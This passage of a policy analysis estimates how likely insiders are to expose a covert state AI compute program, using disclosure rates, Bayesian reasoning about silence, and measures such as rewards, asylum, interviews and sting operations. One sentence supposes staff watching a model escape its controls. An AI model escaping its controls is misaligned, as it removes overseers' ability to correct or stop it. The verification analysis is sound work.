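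The scenario's 500,000 H100s would draw about 500 megawatts, since 10 megawatts supports about 10,000 of them. A state that split them among sites of 10 megawatts or less, which are too small for satellites to find reliably, would need at least 50 sites. If each site had 40 builders and operators, the program would need 2,000 people outside the vetted core. Newer chips do more work for the same power, so the number of sites could be half as large. A single site would need fewer people, but satellites would probably find it.

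The AI Futures Project expects a covert program to be slow, which makes it more likely that somebody would expose it, at least if the yearly risk stays the same. A vetted core of 500 people with a disclosure rate of 1 in 10,000 per person per year has a 39% chance of disclosure over ten years, compared with 14% over three. Adding 2,000 outsiders with the same rate raises the ten-year chance to 92%.

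The project's range covers diversion that the United States fails to establish by "unambiguous evidence", so a violator could succeed by the project's definition even after someone had exposed the program. A technician's account of a suspicious warehouse would be a disclosure but might well fall short of that standard. Pasechnik's testimony about Soviet biological weapons was much stronger evidence than a technician's account, and the Soviet government still denied it for more than a year.

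Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A* that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. Readers also disputed the estimates in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario. One put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at more than 70% if the world had also dismantled its chip factories.

If 500 insiders were the only source of disclosures, a 70% chance of disclosure within three years would require a rate of 80 per 100,000 insiders a year, close to the lab rate and higher than in any of the five past secret programs. A 70% chance within ten years would require a rate of 24, which is within the historical range. Espionage also includes intercepted messages and hacked computers, so the reader's figure could be right even if insiders disclosed at a much lower rate. The same reader argued that most chips wear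 out after about five years. If so, a decade-long project would have to buy replacements, and the number of suppliers who could expose it would keep growing.

### What silence proves

Suppose that, before considering disclosures, an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a given state has a covert program. Three years pass and nobody comes forward. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(program | silence) = 0.1 × S / (0.1 × S + 0.9)

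Here S is the chance that a real program would have stayed silent, and the formula assumes there would be no reports if no program existed.

| Assumption about the program | S | Probability after three silent years |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people at the lab rate | 22% | 2.4% |
| Selection leaves 56% of the lab rate | 43% | 4.6% |
| Tenfold cut from all causes | 86% | 8.7% |
| Tenfold cut, plus 2,000 outsiders at 1 in 10,000 | 47% | 5.0% |
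| Grimes's rate | 99.4% | 9.9% |

If people in a covert AI program disclosed it at the lab rate, silence would cut the probability that the program exists to about a quarter of what it was. If vetting and staff selection cut that rate tenfold, silence would hardly change the probability, and an analyst would be wrong to find it reassuring. Including outsiders such as construction firms and chip dealers restores much of the value of silence as evidence, so their silence may be more useful to a verifier than that of scientists.

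An analyst who began at 50% instead of 10% would end at 18% on the lab rate and 46% after the tenfold cut. One who thinks the weak, middle and strong columns equally likely should average their values of S. The average is 78%, which lowers the 10% only to 7.9%. If the program exists, silence also makes the strong column more likely, so each further silent year is weaker evidence against the program than the one before.

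The verifier must also hear about the disclosure, and both Pasechnik's and Tamm's took more than a year to become public. If only half of all disclosures reach the verifier within the three years, silence at the lab rate leaves a 5.0% probability of a covert program instead of 2.4%, and after the tenfold cut it leaves 9.3%. A government with good intelligence services can therefore infer more from hearing nothing than a member of the public can from seeing nothing in the newspapers.

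### Where the arithmetic is weak

The formula treats each insider's decision as independent, but disclosures from the labs came in clusters. If the 1.5 disclosures expected over three years at the lab rate came in groups of three, the expected number of groups would be 0.5, and the chance of any disclosure would fall from 78% to 39%. Clustering can therefore make silence much weaker evidence that no program exists, even at the same average rate. But a verifier who did hear something would probably hear it from several people, which would make the report easier to believe.

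The formula also gives every insider the same disclosure rate. If instead one in 500 has an even chance of disclosing in any year and the rest would never disclose, the average still starts at the lab rate. But the chance of a disclosure is 58% over three years and 63% over ten, because nearly everyone who was going to disclose has done so by the end of the third year. If vetting and the other causes cut the number of such people to a tenth, the ten-year chance is about 10%, compared with 39% at a constant rate. The AI Futures Project's long timescale then helps the verifier little unless the program keeps hiring.

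Vetting would make a program almost safe if it rejected the only would-be discloser, but would still leave it exposed if it rejected two of three. The state has no way to know which situation it is in.

Finally, disclosure rates can rise while a program is running. People may join believing the work is defensive or years from producing anything dangerous, then watch a model escape its controls or hear their leaders lie to inspectors. Suppose the rate is 1 in 10,000 for two and a half years, and an accident then raises it to the lab rate for the last six months. The chance of a disclosure over the three years is 31%, compared with 14% without the accident, and most of that risk comes after the accident.

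A lack of disclosures in a program's early years is therefore poor evidence about its later years, and staff are most likely to disclose once the danger is plain to them. That may be too late for the verifier if a visit takes as long to arrange as it did after Pasechnik's defection.

### Measures that reach people vetting lets through

A verifier cannot change whom another state hires, but it can try to raise the disclosure rate among the people who pass vetting. The middle estimate is that selection reduces the rate to 56% of its original level, so a measure that multiplied disclosures by 1.8 would cancel the reduction. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs simple and ready to use, but nobody has measured how much any such program raises the disclosure rate in a hostile state.

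The best evidence is for rewards, though it comes from business. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A 2010 study of large American corporate frauds by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. Health care is the industry where informants can most often claim a share of the money recovered for the government. If rewards caused the whole difference between the industries and had the same effect on a secret program, they would roughly triple the rate, and the middle estimate of 14% would rise to 36%.

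Rewards would probably work less well for a covert AI program than they did for health-care informants, who had courts to protect them and did not have to flee the country. The signatories would also have to pay the rewards from their own funds, because nobody will collect a penalty from a state that denies having a program. Rewards may work better with builders and dealers, whose finances the state is less likely to have checked.

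Offers of asylum work on people who already want to speak but fear the consequences, including those who would stay silent to protect a spouse or child. The cases of Pasechnik and Alibek show that vetted scientists will use a safe place abroad if they can reach one. No study compares disclosure with and without an offer of asylum. Such offers also attract false claims. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and described mobile biological weapons laboratories. American officials used his account to argue for war in 2003, and he admitted in 2011 that he had made it up.

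Interviews reach insiders who would never come forward on their own, and they put the question to many people at once. If inspectors interviewed 100 insiders and each had a 1% chance of giving the program away, the chance that at least one did so would be 63%, the same as from 1,000 person-years of waiting at the lab rate. The difficulty is finding insiders to interview. Scher proposes interviewing researchers known to have the relevant skills, and estimates that there are tens of thousands of them. If a program had recruited 500 of 20,000 such researchers, one in 40 would be an insider, and inspectors might notice who had stopped publishing or changed jobs without explanation.

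Treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention already let inspectors interview a facility's staff, but such interviews have a discouraging record under pressure. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to question scientists in private and to take them abroad with their families. By 7 March 2003 the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and 10 had accepted on the inspectors' terms. None had gone abroad when the invasion began later that month. Iraq turned out to have no active program, so the scientists who refused were not hiding one, but governments already convinced of Iraq's guilt had seen their reluctance as evidence of it.

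Scher also suggests that leaders publicly tell their staff to report forbidden research even if a superior ordered it. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, gave a similar order to a thoroughly vetted staff, telling them to report any activity outside the agency's legal charter. Their replies filled about 700 pages, later known as the Family Jewels, and many of the people who wrote them had known about the activities for years. A leader who had authorised a covert program would not want such reports, but might still have to give the instruction if the agreement required it, and refusing would give other governments some evidence of a violation.

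Sting operations would make it harder for a state to hire for a covert program. Scher proposes that investigators pose as recruiters for a secret project to catch researchers willing to join one. Researchers who had heard of such operations would be warier of genuine offers, and some would report them. The state would then have fewer willing candidates to choose from, which would weaken its screening just as excluding people with foreign ties does.
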